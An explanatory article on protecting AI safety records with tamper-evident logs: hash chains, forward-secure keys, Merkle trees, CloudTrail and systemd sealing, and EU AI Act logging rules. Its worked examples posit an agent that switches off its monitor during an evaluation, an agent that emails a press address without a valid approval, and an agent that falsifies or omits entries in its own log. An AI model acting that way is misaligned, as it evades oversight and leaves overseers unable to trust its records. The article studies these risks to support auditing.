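# Tamper-Evident and Immutable Logs for AI Safety Records, and the Limits of Air-Gapped Audit Trails

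## What AI safety records are and what it means to protect them

AI safety records are developers' and operators' records of what their AI systems did, how the systems performed in tests, and what people decided about them. Many take the form of an audit log (or audit trail), a time-ordered record of events that helps people establish later what happened. An engineer may use the log to find a fault. A customer, regulator or court may also rely on it, and has reason to ask whether anyone changed it after the event. Operators can protect a log with cryptography that reveals changes, storage that prevents changes, or a copy on a machine with no network connection. None of these methods shows by itself that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event.

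### A dispute over an approval

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) presents a teaching case that depends on this difference. A firm uses an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to summarise the documents in a folder and email them to people. The firm says that a person approves every email before it goes to an outside address. On 6 March 2026, the agent sends the disputed email, with an attachment, to a press address. The agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the firm could cite that entry as the approval. An outsider has to decide whether to believe the firm's claim.

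The firm's policy requires more than a click. Each external email with an attachment must be covered by a grant, which names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand on the firm's authorization server. For an email of 4 March, the records all match. The agent's log names a grant, the server recorded a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded delivery of the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. For an email of 6 March, the gateway recorded a delivery, but the server's log contains no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the period, the firm's statement is false. If the firm had lost that log, as it did for a third email during a storage migration, nobody could tell whether a grant covered the email, and Zhao and colleagues would call the question undecidable.

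So the outcome depends on who wrote each record and who could have changed it, and much less on what the agent's own log contains. Zhao and colleagues treat the authorization server and the mail gateway as independent because other teams run them. That is reasonable if the suspect is the agent or the team behind it. An outsider who suspects the whole firm is worse off, because the firm's identity team exports one log, its IT department exports the other, and no outside party holds anything to compare them with.

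### Kinds of record and their writers

An agent's actions are the most obvious thing to record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts every tool call, external request, file operation, database query, approval and delegation to another agent as relevant. Developers also keep records from before deployment. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide, which explains how engineering tools can help meet the EU's logging rules, includes experiment tracking and data versioning alongside the log of a deployed model's outputs.

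| Record | What it contains | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | Instructions, model outputs, tool calls and their results | The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls |
| Approval | Who allowed which action, and when | The harness's own interface, or a separate authorization server |
| Record of effects | Emails delivered, payments made, files changed | A gateway, or the service that carried out the action |
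| Evaluation result | Model version, test tasks, scores | A test harness run by the developer or an outside evaluator |
| Development record | Data versions, training settings, run identifiers | Experiment-tracking and data-versioning software |
| Inference log | Inputs and outputs of a deployed model, with times and versions | The software that serves the model |
| Incident report | What went wrong, whom it affected, what staff did | The operator's staff |

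Most of these writers are programs the operator controls, and the harness is the most important because it produces the only record of many agent actions. An approval that the harness writes about its own agent is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a separate server, even if the two entries are worded identically.

A record can also be so incomplete that it is of little use. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer cannot distinguish this from an ordinary send.

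Protection against later changes is rare. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. In their own test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That is very little compared with the time a language model takes to respond, so speed does not seem to be the obstacle.

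### An eight-entry log

Suppose a developer tests a model before release. Under the developer's rules, a failed task blocks the release unless a safety reviewer signs off. The test harness writes eight entries.

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Run opened: model M, version 4.2, five tasks |
| 2 | 09:06 | Task 1: passed |
| 3 | 09:14 | Task 2: passed |
| 4 | 09:21 | Task 3: failed, agent switched off its monitor |
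| 5 | 09:30 | Task 4: passed |
| 6 | 09:37 | Task 5: passed |
| 7 | 09:40 | Run closed: four of five tasks passed |
| 8 | 11:15 | Reviewer approved release |

Someone who wants the release to look uncontroversial might change entry 4 to "passed" and would then have to adjust entry 7 to match. Vendors use four easily confused words to describe protection against such changes.

A log is *tamper-evident* if someone who checks it can detect any later change. It is *tamper-resistant* if changing it is difficult, for instance because only two administrators can write to the disk. *Tamper-proof* means that change is impossible. Zhao and colleagues say no available evidence can settle whether a log is tamper-proof, and advise buyers who see the claim in a sales document to ask which record the agent does not write. *Immutable*, or write-once, storage prevents data from being altered or deleted until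 a set date.

A log can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the developer computes a fingerprint of the whole eight-entry log and gives it to an outside auditor, but keeps the log itself on an ordinary disk. The log is tamper-evident, because an altered entry 4 would no longer match the auditor's fingerprint. But an administrator can still erase the file. The auditor would then know that a log had existed and was gone, but could not recover its entries from the 32-byte fingerprint.

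If the developer moves the log to write-once storage with a seven-year retention date, nobody can erase it during that time. But if the reviewer was on leave that day and a release script filled in entry 8 by default, the storage will keep the false approval unchanged for seven years.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of agent records on a scale with four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. This scale combines two different properties. Append-only storage stops people from deleting or reordering entries, whereas chains and signatures let a reader detect that someone has done so. A signed log on an ordinary disk reaches the top level, but it can still be erased. It seems safer to ask separately whether a change would be noticed and whether the record would survive it.

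*Integrity* also has more than one meaning. In work on secure logging, it usually means that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them, while *completeness* means that the log has an entry for every event that belonged in it. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European standards body CEN, uses an older definition of integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". A log can have integrity in the first sense but fail CEN's definition, as entry 8 does when no reviewer approved anything.

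### Hashes, signatures and authentication codes

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Logs usually use SHA-256, whose output has 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, but finding any such pair by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, and finding a second input that matches the hash of a given entry takes about 2^256. Neither is feasible. However, computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can edit a log entry and the hash stored next to it can replace both. Detecting the edit requires a copy of the original hash that the editor cannot change.

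Hashing records creates two practical problems. First, software can write the same record in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order, and each version has a different hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for AI agents, therefore requires every implementation to convert a record to one standard form before hashing it. Second, a hash can reveal the data it replaces when there are only a few possible values. The format stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the data, on the ground that nobody can reverse a hash. This protects a long document, but if a field can only be "passed" or "failed", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches.

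A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret. The signer has two linked keys, a private key sk and a public key pk. From a message m, the signer computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(pk, m, σ), which accepts only if the signature is valid for exactly that message. Without sk, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. In Sharif's format, signing is optional. The agent hashes the record and signs the hash with a common elliptic-curve method, which produces a 64-byte signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these bytes, but not when, since the signer can write any date into the record. The format therefore has room for a timestamp from an outside authority. If the harness signs with a key stored on its own machine, whoever controls that machine can edit entry 4 and produce a valid signature for the altered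 version.

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key k, which the writer and the checker share. The writer computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) for each entry m and stores it with the entry, and the checker recomputes the tag and compares the two. The most common construction, HMAC, needs only a hash function H: HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)), where opad and ipad are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. MACs take much less computation than signatures, which matters when a system writes thousands of entries a second. However, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. An operator can use a MAC to satisfy itself that an intruder did not alter its log, but it is harder to convince an outsider, who would need the key and would still have to take the operator's word that nobody at the firm used it to write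 new tags.

### What can go wrong, and who might cause it

Seven faults can affect a record. An *edit* changes an entry, as when "failed" becomes "passed". A *deletion* removes an entry from the middle. *Truncation* removes entries from the end. Without entries 4 to 8, for example, the run appears to have stopped early after two passes. Truncation is listed separately from deletion because the remaining entries are genuine and in order, so a reader who has only those entries may find nothing wrong. *Reordering* changes the sequence. If entries 7 and 8 are swapped, the reviewer seems to have approved the release before the results were in.

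*Equivocation* means showing different versions of one log to different people. The developer could give its board the log that records the failure and give a regulator a log in which all five tasks passed. Each version may pass every check on its own. The board and the regulator will discover the discrepancy only if they compare their versions.

The remaining two faults occur when the log is being written. *Omission* means that an event never enters the log, for example because the developer ran the five tasks twice and recorded only the better run. *Fabrication* means that the log has an entry for something that never happened, such as the approval in entry 8. A reader who holds a fingerprint of the genuine earlier version can check for the other five faults by comparing the log against it. Omission and fabrication leave no such version, so the reader needs a second record from another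 writer (Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for omitted actions).

Sharif argues that a false entry would break the chain of hashes unless the attacker also rewrote everything after it. This is true of an entry inserted into the middle of the log, but an attacker who can write to the live log can more easily add the false entry at the end, where there are no later entries to rewrite.

Three parties might cause these faults. An *intruder* gets into the machine without authorization. Entries written before the break-in were genuine when the software wrote them, and the intruder usually wants to remove the traces of the break-in. An *insider* has legitimate access to the system, the log, its keys or its storage. Insiders are harder to guard against because they may be able to cause any of the seven faults without breaking any security measures. For example, the engineer who administers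 the log server may also have a bonus that depends on the release.

The third party is the *recorded system*. An AI agent that can write to its own log, or influence the harness that does, can leave things out or put false things in. Sharif accepts that this makes an agent's records of its own actions weaker evidence, and recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write them in more demanding deployments. Sharif adds that such a component has no incentive to falsify anything. That may be true of the program, but the operator also owns the gateway, and the operator's staff can have incentives to falsify records.

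How much an auditor can conclude depends on which faults the auditor thinks possible. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent and its team may leave out actions or record approvals that nobody gave, but never invent actions. Under that assumption, the agent's own entry for the email of 6 March is good evidence that it sent the email. The assumption is plausible in this case, since few agents would gain from inventing a violation. It is less plausible for evaluation records, because a developer could gain a good deal by recording tests that never took place.

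### What the rules require

The EU AI Act has the most general legal duties to log. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and those in products covered by the legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise it in use. The article prescribes particular contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

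*Article 19*, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, places a parallel duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs under the party's control.

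None of the three provisions mentions tampering. A company that kept its logs for six months in a database that any administrator could edit would satisfy their wording. One could argue that the Act's general cybersecurity requirement, in Article 15, extends to logs, but that is an inference, and the logging articles do not make it. (US broker-dealers, by contrast, work under a record rule that does address alteration.)

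These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it does affect which systems they cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit a range of duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety legislation gives equivalent protection.

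The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over records. These powers cover, with exceptions, AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Office may order an operator to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance, seal books and records during an inspection, and impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A retention order preserves the log as it stands when the order arrives, so it doesn't protect against earlier changes.

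Technical standards may fill part of the gap. CEN's draft standard prEN 18229-1, which is meant to support the AI Act, has a clause on "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. CEN sent the draft out for comment on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. Zhao and colleagues found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The CEN draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that, according to Zhao and colleagues, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026.

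Two documents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, address tampering more directly. Sharif's format, an individual proposal of August 2026 that expires on 19 February 2027, requires a chain of SHA-256 hashes through each session's records. Its legal sections still give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, and they wrongly describe ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, when both are about logging.

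The other document, the September 2026 draft of the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. It covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Zhao and colleagues quote its requirement that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", and point out that a "MUST" in such a draft creates no legal duty and binds only those who choose to implement the draft. The draft also sets seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of a message. A log could meet that minimum and pass every check for tampering without containing the press address the agent emailed on 6 March.

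## Hash chains and keys that are destroyed after use

Sharif's format and many similar designs protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on everything before it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven tools that developers commonly use to trace AI agents, including LangSmith and Datadog, and found that none offered cryptographic tamper evidence for stored traces.

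### Linking the eight entries

Call the entries of the evaluation log E_1 to E_8, and start from a fixed value Y_0, such as 32 zero bytes. For each new entry, the harness computes

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1} ‖ E_j)

and stores Y_j next to the entry. Y_4 depends on entry 4 and on Y_3, which depends on entry 3 and on Y_2, and so on back to the start. Y_8 therefore depends on the whole log.

Suppose someone changes entry 4 from "failed" to "passed" and touches nothing else. When a checker recomputes the chain from Y_0, the first three values match the stored ones. The fourth does not, and neither do the fifth to the eighth, because each is computed from the value before it. If the editor has also replaced the stored Y_4 with the correct hash of the new text, the first mismatch moves to entry 5. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

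But the editor can also recompute Y_4 to Y_8, which takes only five hashes and requires no secret. The result is a valid chain for a run in which task 3 passed, and only someone with a copy of the original Y_8 can detect the change. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) accepts this limit for a gateway that approves or blocks AI agents' tool calls and chains its decisions with SHA-256. Someone who can rewrite the gateway's entire audit database escapes detection unless an outside party holds the latest hash.

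Truncating the log is even easier. If the editor deletes entries 4 to 8 and their hashes, the remaining three entries form a valid chain that ends in Y_3.

### A new key for every entry

A message authentication code would prevent the recomputation, but an intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets the key. The logger therefore uses each key briefly, derives the next one from it with a one-way function, and destroys the old one. This gives the log *forward integrity*, which means that nobody can undetectably change entries written before a break-in, even with the key in use at the time.

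In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with the first definition of this property for logs. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998), Bellare and Yee build forward-secure authentication codes from a generator that produces a sequence of keys. Their logging scheme changes the key once per time period and ends each period with an entry that records how many entries the period contains.

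*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme that changes the key after every log entry. The scheme has two main parties: a logging machine, which an attacker might take over, and a trusted verifier elsewhere.

1. The logging machine picks a random starting secret A_0 and sends it to the verifier, encrypted and signed. The verifier returns a hash of the message, and the machine records the exchange at the start of the log.
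2. For entry j, the machine derives an encryption key K_j from A_j and the entry's type W_j, and encrypts the content to get C_j.
3. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = H(Y_{j−1} ‖ C_j ‖ W_j).
4. It authenticates the new link: Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j).
5. It stores W_j, C_j, Y_j and Z_j as the log entry.
6. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash" ‖ A_j), and irretrievably erases A_j and K_j.

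The verifier still has A_0 and can work out any later key. To check entry 8, it applies step 6 eight times to get A_8 and recomputes Z_8. The encryption lets the verifier give a reviewer the K_j for selected entries, so that the reviewer can read them but cannot forge them, because nobody can derive A_j from K_j. The log's integrity does not depend on the encryption.

The exchange in step 1 guards against deletion of the whole log. Once the verifier has A_0, it expects a log to exist. If the verifier's reply does not arrive in time, the machine writes an entry recording the reason and closes the log. Without this rule, an intruder could erase everything and claim that the reply never came.

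### What survives a break-in

An attacker who takes control just after the machine finishes entry t gets entries up to t and the key A_{t+1}. In the evaluation log, an attacker who arrives at 09:25 finds entries 1 to 4 and A_5. Calculating A_4 from A_5 would mean inverting the hash function, so the attacker cannot read entry 4 or produce a valid Z_4 for an altered version.

The intruder can write anything in the fifth and later entries and give them valid tags. The intruder can also delete entries 1 to 4, since no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, as Schneier and Kelsey point out. If the intruder arrives before the machine has erased A_4, entry 4 is unprotected too. An intruder who got in without leaving a trace can let the log continue, or stage a fake attack hours later, so a log that verifies does not prove that the machine was uncompromised at any given time.

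Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct tag on the last link authenticates every earlier entry, since that link depends on all of them. Ma and Tsudik show that this fails after a break-in. The intruder of 09:25 changes entry 4, recomputes the hashes from Y_4 onwards, leaves the old Z_4 in place, and uses A_5 and its successors to write valid tags for the later entries. If a reviewer submits only Y_8 and Z_8, the verifier will accept the log as genuine. The verifier detects the forgery when it receives the full log and checks every tag, because Z_4 no longer matches. Ma and Tsudik call this weakness delayed detection.

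The scheme depends on old keys being erased. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, note that secure erasure is hard to guarantee and is a research topic of its own. A backup or virtual-machine snapshot from 09:00 might contain A_1, which is enough to rewrite the entire run. An operator who controls the machine from the beginning can copy A_0 before the first entry. Forward integrity therefore protects a log against someone who gains access later, such as an outside intruder, but not against the developer that set it up, who may be the suspect in a dispute over a safety evaluation.

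### Logs that stop too early

Suppose the intruder breaks in at noon, after all eight entries are written, and deletes entries 4 to 8. The hashes and tags of the first three entries are still valid. Schneier and Kelsey expected the verifier to notice the loss at its next contact with the machine. Ma and Tsudik object that the verifier cannot know how many entries to expect unless the machine logs at a fixed rate, and most systems write an entry only when something happens. The objection holds only if logging stops after the deletion, because the next entry would need A_4, which no longer exists, and the verifier would see the break.

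One remedy is to number the entries. Numbering reveals a gap in the middle of the log but not entries missing from the end, so the verifier also needs some expectation of when the next entry is due. Bellare and Yee's entry at the end of each period provides this if the periods follow the clock. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, sign the counter values separately and prove that a successful truncation would require forging one of those signatures.

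Another remedy is for the machine to write a final authenticated closing entry when the log is complete, then destroy the last key. Nobody can then cut the log at entry 3 and write a valid closing entry there. The "run closed" line in entry 7 is not a closing entry in this sense, because the log continues after it. A closing entry doesn't help while the log is still open or if the machine loses power before writing one, and an attacker can crash the machine to explain why the entry is missing. Van der Veeken (2018), in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, therefore protects the last entry itself. One of the thesis's two designs puts entries at pseudorandom positions in the file, which makes it hard for an attacker to tell which entries came last.

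Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to merge all the tags into one:

μ_j = H(μ_{j−1} ‖ MAC(A_j, E_j))

The machine keeps only the newest value and erases the previous aggregate, the individual tag and the key. At noon, the intruder finds μ_8. To pass off the first three entries as the whole log, the intruder needs μ_3, and computing it requires keys that the machine has destroyed. The method also saves space, since the earlier scheme needs at least 512 bits per entry for a hash and a tag. However, an old copy of the file that includes μ_3 would let the intruder restore the log to that point. A failed check also does not show which entry is at fault, a limitation that Yavuz and colleagues observe in aggregate signatures.

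### Who can check and who can forge

Anyone who holds A_0 can forge tags as well as check them, as with any message authentication code. If a regulator holds it, the developer can claim that the regulator forged an embarrassing entry. Ma and Tsudik reduce the problem by keeping two aggregates with separate starting keys, one for reviewers and one for a trusted server. A reviewer can then forge the first aggregate but not the second, and the server will catch the forgery when it eventually checks the log.

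Public-key schemes let a verifier check a log without being able to forge entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating a log from verifying it, so the verifier does not need the secret that produced the entries. Ma and Tsudik add signature aggregation. In their scheme, the logging machine registers a public key with a certification authority, signs each entry with a private key that changes every time, and combines the signatures into one.

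| Scheme | Keys | Resists truncation | Resists delayed detection | Works without an online server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Yee | Secret | No | No | No |
| Schneier and Kelsey | Secret | No | No | No |
| Ma and Tsudik, first scheme | Secret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Holt and Seamons | Public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and Tsudik, second scheme | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Signing every entry with a new key takes computing time. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of the three signature methods that Ma and Tsudik tested took 5.55 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, and about 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries. The slowest took 30 milliseconds and about 331 seconds. Either is fast enough for an agent that makes a tool call every few seconds, even on hardware from 2008, but may be too slow for a busy server. The design by Yavuz and colleagues makes verification much faster,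 requiring a small fixed number of slow operations however long the log is, plus a hash for each entry. But a central party generates all the signing keys in advance, so that party could forge entries.

No choice of keys can stop the signer from signing a false record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili, whose system signs and timestamps complete records of agent runs, concedes that anyone who holds the key can do this and that no later check will detect it.

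### How many events are at risk

Schneier and Kelsey describe their method as a trade-off between how often the machine contacts the verifier and how often one expects break-ins. With a reliable, fast and permanent connection, the machine could send every entry away at once and would not need the scheme at all. Otherwise some recent events are always exposed, and a simple formula gives the maximum number:

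events at risk = event rate × interval between commitments

A record is committed once it, or a hash that covers it, is beyond the attacker's reach. Suppose a group of agents makes 40 tool calls a minute and the operator commits the log once an hour. Up to 40 × 60 = 2,400 calls are at risk in a break-in. If a break-in is equally likely at any moment, the average is half that, or 1,200. Committing every five minutes reduces the maximum to 200.

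How much of a log is exposed can differ between kinds of tampering. With a fresh key for each entry, an intruder can alter at most the entry the machine is working on, but can still truncate the log as far back as the last commitment held elsewhere.

### AWS CloudTrail

CloudTrail records the calls that people and programs make to Amazon's cloud services from a customer's account, and delivers the log files to the customer's own storage. Every hour it adds a digest file. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the names and hashes of the log files delivered in the past hour and the signature of the previous digest. The digests therefore form a hash chain. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains that CloudTrail signs each digest using RSA, a public-key method, with a private key specific to the region. Without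 that key, a customer's administrator can delete files from the storage but cannot recompute the chain. This removes the main weakness of a chain that the harness keeps for itself.

AWS's validation command detects log files and digests that have been changed or deleted. It checks only the log files that a digest names, so it does not check a file that someone has planted in the folder. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so a checker can tell a quiet hour from a missing digest. If someone stops logging and restarts it, AWS begins a new chain that does not refer back to an earlier digest. An auditor should ask about every restart, since an administrator could have switched logging off for the hours in question.

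According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for new trails created in the web console, while the command-line tool has a separate option for it. The protection starts when CloudTrail delivers a file and covers only CloudTrail's own events. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, the digests do not cover the prompts and responses of an agent run, which are usually what an investigator of an AI incident most wants to see.

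### The systemd journal

Most Linux distributions use systemd to start and manage programs, and its journal collects their log messages. Since 2012 the journal has had an optional sealing feature that uses evolving keys. The administrator generates the keys and keeps a verification key on another machine. The logging machine authenticates its messages with a key that it replaces, by default, every 15 minutes. The verifier can compute the key for any period without computing the ones before it.

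A fifteen-minute sealing period leaves recent entries in the evaluation log open to alteration. If a period runs from 09:15 to 09:30, the intruder who arrives at 09:25 finds the key that will seal entry 4, written at 09:21, and can change its result from fail to pass. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme would have protected that entry.

Dörre and Ottenhues found three more serious weaknesses, all present since 2012. An intruder could forge messages for any time in the past, because the verification tool did not check that the key used for a seal belonged to the same period as the messages. An intruder could truncate the log, because the tool accepted missing periods. An intruder could also hide particular entries from people who viewed the log through filters, because the tool did not fully check the indexes that the filters rely on. In each case the tool reported no problem. The underlying cryptography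 was sound, but the journal used it incorrectly and the tool's checks were incomplete.

In version 255, the systemd developers adopted fixes for the first two weaknesses. The tool now requires each message's time to fall within the period of its key. The journal also seals quiet periods and marks the last seal of each period, so a missing period can be detected. Dörre and Ottenhues prove that forging a finished period under the corrected scheme would require breaking the authentication code. They also offered a patch for the third weakness, but version 255 did not include it. Messages from the period in which the break-in occurs remain unprotected.

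Some distributions leave out Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS). In June 2022, the systemd maintainer Jędrzejewski-Szmek asked whether anyone used it and remarked that an attacker could simply delete older journals (*are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?*). A package changelog hosted by CentOS shows that Jędrzejewski-Szmek dropped the sealing code later that month. Jędrzejewski-Szmek's *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal* (2023) proposed removing the feature from systemd itself. Users in the Fedora forum thread *Systemd journal forward secure sealing* report that their systems lack it.

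Other systems still rely on this kind of protection. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a system that turns on journal sealing whenever its logging is on, keeps separate keys for the host and each virtual machine, and by default verifies the seals at every start. The logging program syslog-ng has an alternative that, according to its *The secure logging manual page*, encrypts each entry with its own key and discards the key immediately. Operators can check whether the systemd version is available by asking the journal to generate sealing keys. If the feature is missing, the command fails with an explanatory error message.

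## Merkle trees and outside witnesses

An auditor who holds only the last hash of a chain, Y_8, can check entry 4 only by obtaining every later entry and recomputing the chain to the end. That is easy with eight entries, but a group of agents may write millions, and the later ones may contain data the auditor has no right to see. A *Merkle tree* is a tree of hashes that summarizes many entries in one short value and lets the operator prove facts about single entries with a few hashes. Outsiders can monitor a large log by storing and comparing only that short value.

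### The tree over eight entries

The harness hashes each entry to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one value is left. If N_ab is the hash that covers entries a to b, then:

L_j = H(0 ‖ E_j) for each entry

N_12 = H(1 ‖ L_1 ‖ L_2), and likewise for N_34, N_56 and N_78

N_14 = H(1 ‖ N_12 ‖ N_34) and N_58 = H(1 ‖ N_56 ‖ N_78)

R_8 = H(1 ‖ N_14 ‖ N_58)

```
                    R_8
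            /                 \
         N_14                 N_58
        /     \              /     \
     N_12     N_34        N_56     N_78
     /  \     /  \        /  \     /  \
   L_1  L_2 L_3  L_4    L_5  L_6 L_7  L_8
```

The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish leaves from higher nodes. Without them, someone could present the 64 bytes of N_12 ‖ N_34 as a log entry. The top value, R_8, is the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to produce the *log head*, which commits the operator to the whole log at that moment.

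An auditor who has the log head wants to check that entry 4 reads "failed". The developer sends the entry and three hashes, L_3, N_12 and N_58. The auditor computes:

1. L_4 = H(0 ‖ E_4)
2. N_34 = H(1 ‖ L_3 ‖ L_4)
3. N_14 = H(1 ‖ N_12 ‖ N_34)
4. R = H(1 ‖ N_14 ‖ N_58)

If R equals the signed root R_8, the entry is in the log at that position. This check uses an *inclusion proof* of three hashes, which take up 96 bytes. If the developer had sent an entry that read "passed", L_4 and every value above it would differ, and nobody could feasibly find other hashes that would still produce R_8. The auditor does not see any other entry in full, but could guess one as short as entry 3 from its hash.

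### Proving that a later log extends an earlier one

An inclusion proof concerns one head. The auditor also needs to know that today's log still contains everything in last week's. Suppose the harness sends the auditor a head at 09:37, after six entries, and another at 11:15, after eight. In the form of the tree that RFC 6962 uses (the original specification of Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website certificates), the earlier root is R_6 = H(1 ‖ N_14 ‖ N_56). The developer sends N_14, N_56 and N_78, and the auditor makes two checks:

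1. H(1 ‖ N_14 ‖ N_56) must equal R_6.
2. H(1 ‖ N_14 ‖ H(1 ‖ N_56 ‖ N_78)) must equal R_8.

Both calculations use the same N_14 and N_56, so the first six entries are identical in the two logs. This is a *consistency proof*. If someone had changed entry 4 between the two heads, the new tree would have a different N_14, and no single value could pass both checks.

In a log of n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds one hash. A consistency proof is about as long. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built an RFC 6962 tree into a program that records and restricts what AI agents do on a personal computer. Its inclusion proofs measured 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes. An inclusion proof needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, in a log of 80 million entries, and at most 30 hashes in a log of a billion.

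### An untrusted logger

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind for a harsher threat model than Schneier and Kelsey's. They never trust the logger, so their design, unlike forward integrity, also applies to a developer that intends to falsify its log from the first day.

Merkle tree logs rely on trust in parties other than the logger. A client (the program that submits events) must behave correctly while submitting an event. The logger replies with a signed head, which the client must pass to auditors immediately so that it cannot later help the logger rewrite the event. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. Auditors then demand consistency proofs between the heads they receive and inclusion proofs for events that interest them. If the logger knows that nobody will check a particular head, it can tamper freely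 with the events that only this head covers. An auditor may check a random sample, because a logger that cheats regularly will almost certainly be caught eventually.

Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from thirteen university servers over 106 hours and replayed them twenty times to get 80 million test events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes. This is larger than the 864 bytes above because each node in their tree also carries searchable labels and the proof includes extra hashes that lead to the newest event. A hash chain would need an average of 40 million 20-byte hashes, or 800 megabytes, for the same proof.

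The logger handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core of that era, and 83% of its running time went to signatures. Moving the signing elsewhere would raise the rate to 10,500 events a second. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes in addition to the 14 gigabytes of events. The logger could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events in memory, but only 32 a second for older events scattered across the disk.

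The labels let an auditor of safety records search for one kind of entry and check that none are missing. Suppose the harness flags every failed task. A node gets the flag if either node below it has one, and the hashes cover the flags. In the evaluation log, entry 4, N_34, N_14 and the root have the flag. An auditor who asks for all failures receives entry 4 and can see that N_12 and N_58 have no flag, so the developer has not held back another flagged entry. The developer can use the same method to delete routine entries and prove that it deleted nothing with a flag. When Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting all events except those from one server, 1.92% of the events remained and the stored tree shrank to 2.29% of its full size. The logger can no longer produce proofs for heads that fall within the deleted stretches, so auditors have to check those heads before the deletion. The method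 also relies on the harness to set the flags correctly.

### Two logs that both pass

A Merkle tree does not by itself prevent equivocation. Suppose the developer again gives the board the log with the failure and gives the regulator a log with five passes. The developer can build a tree over each version and sign both roots, and every inclusion and consistency proof within each version will be valid.

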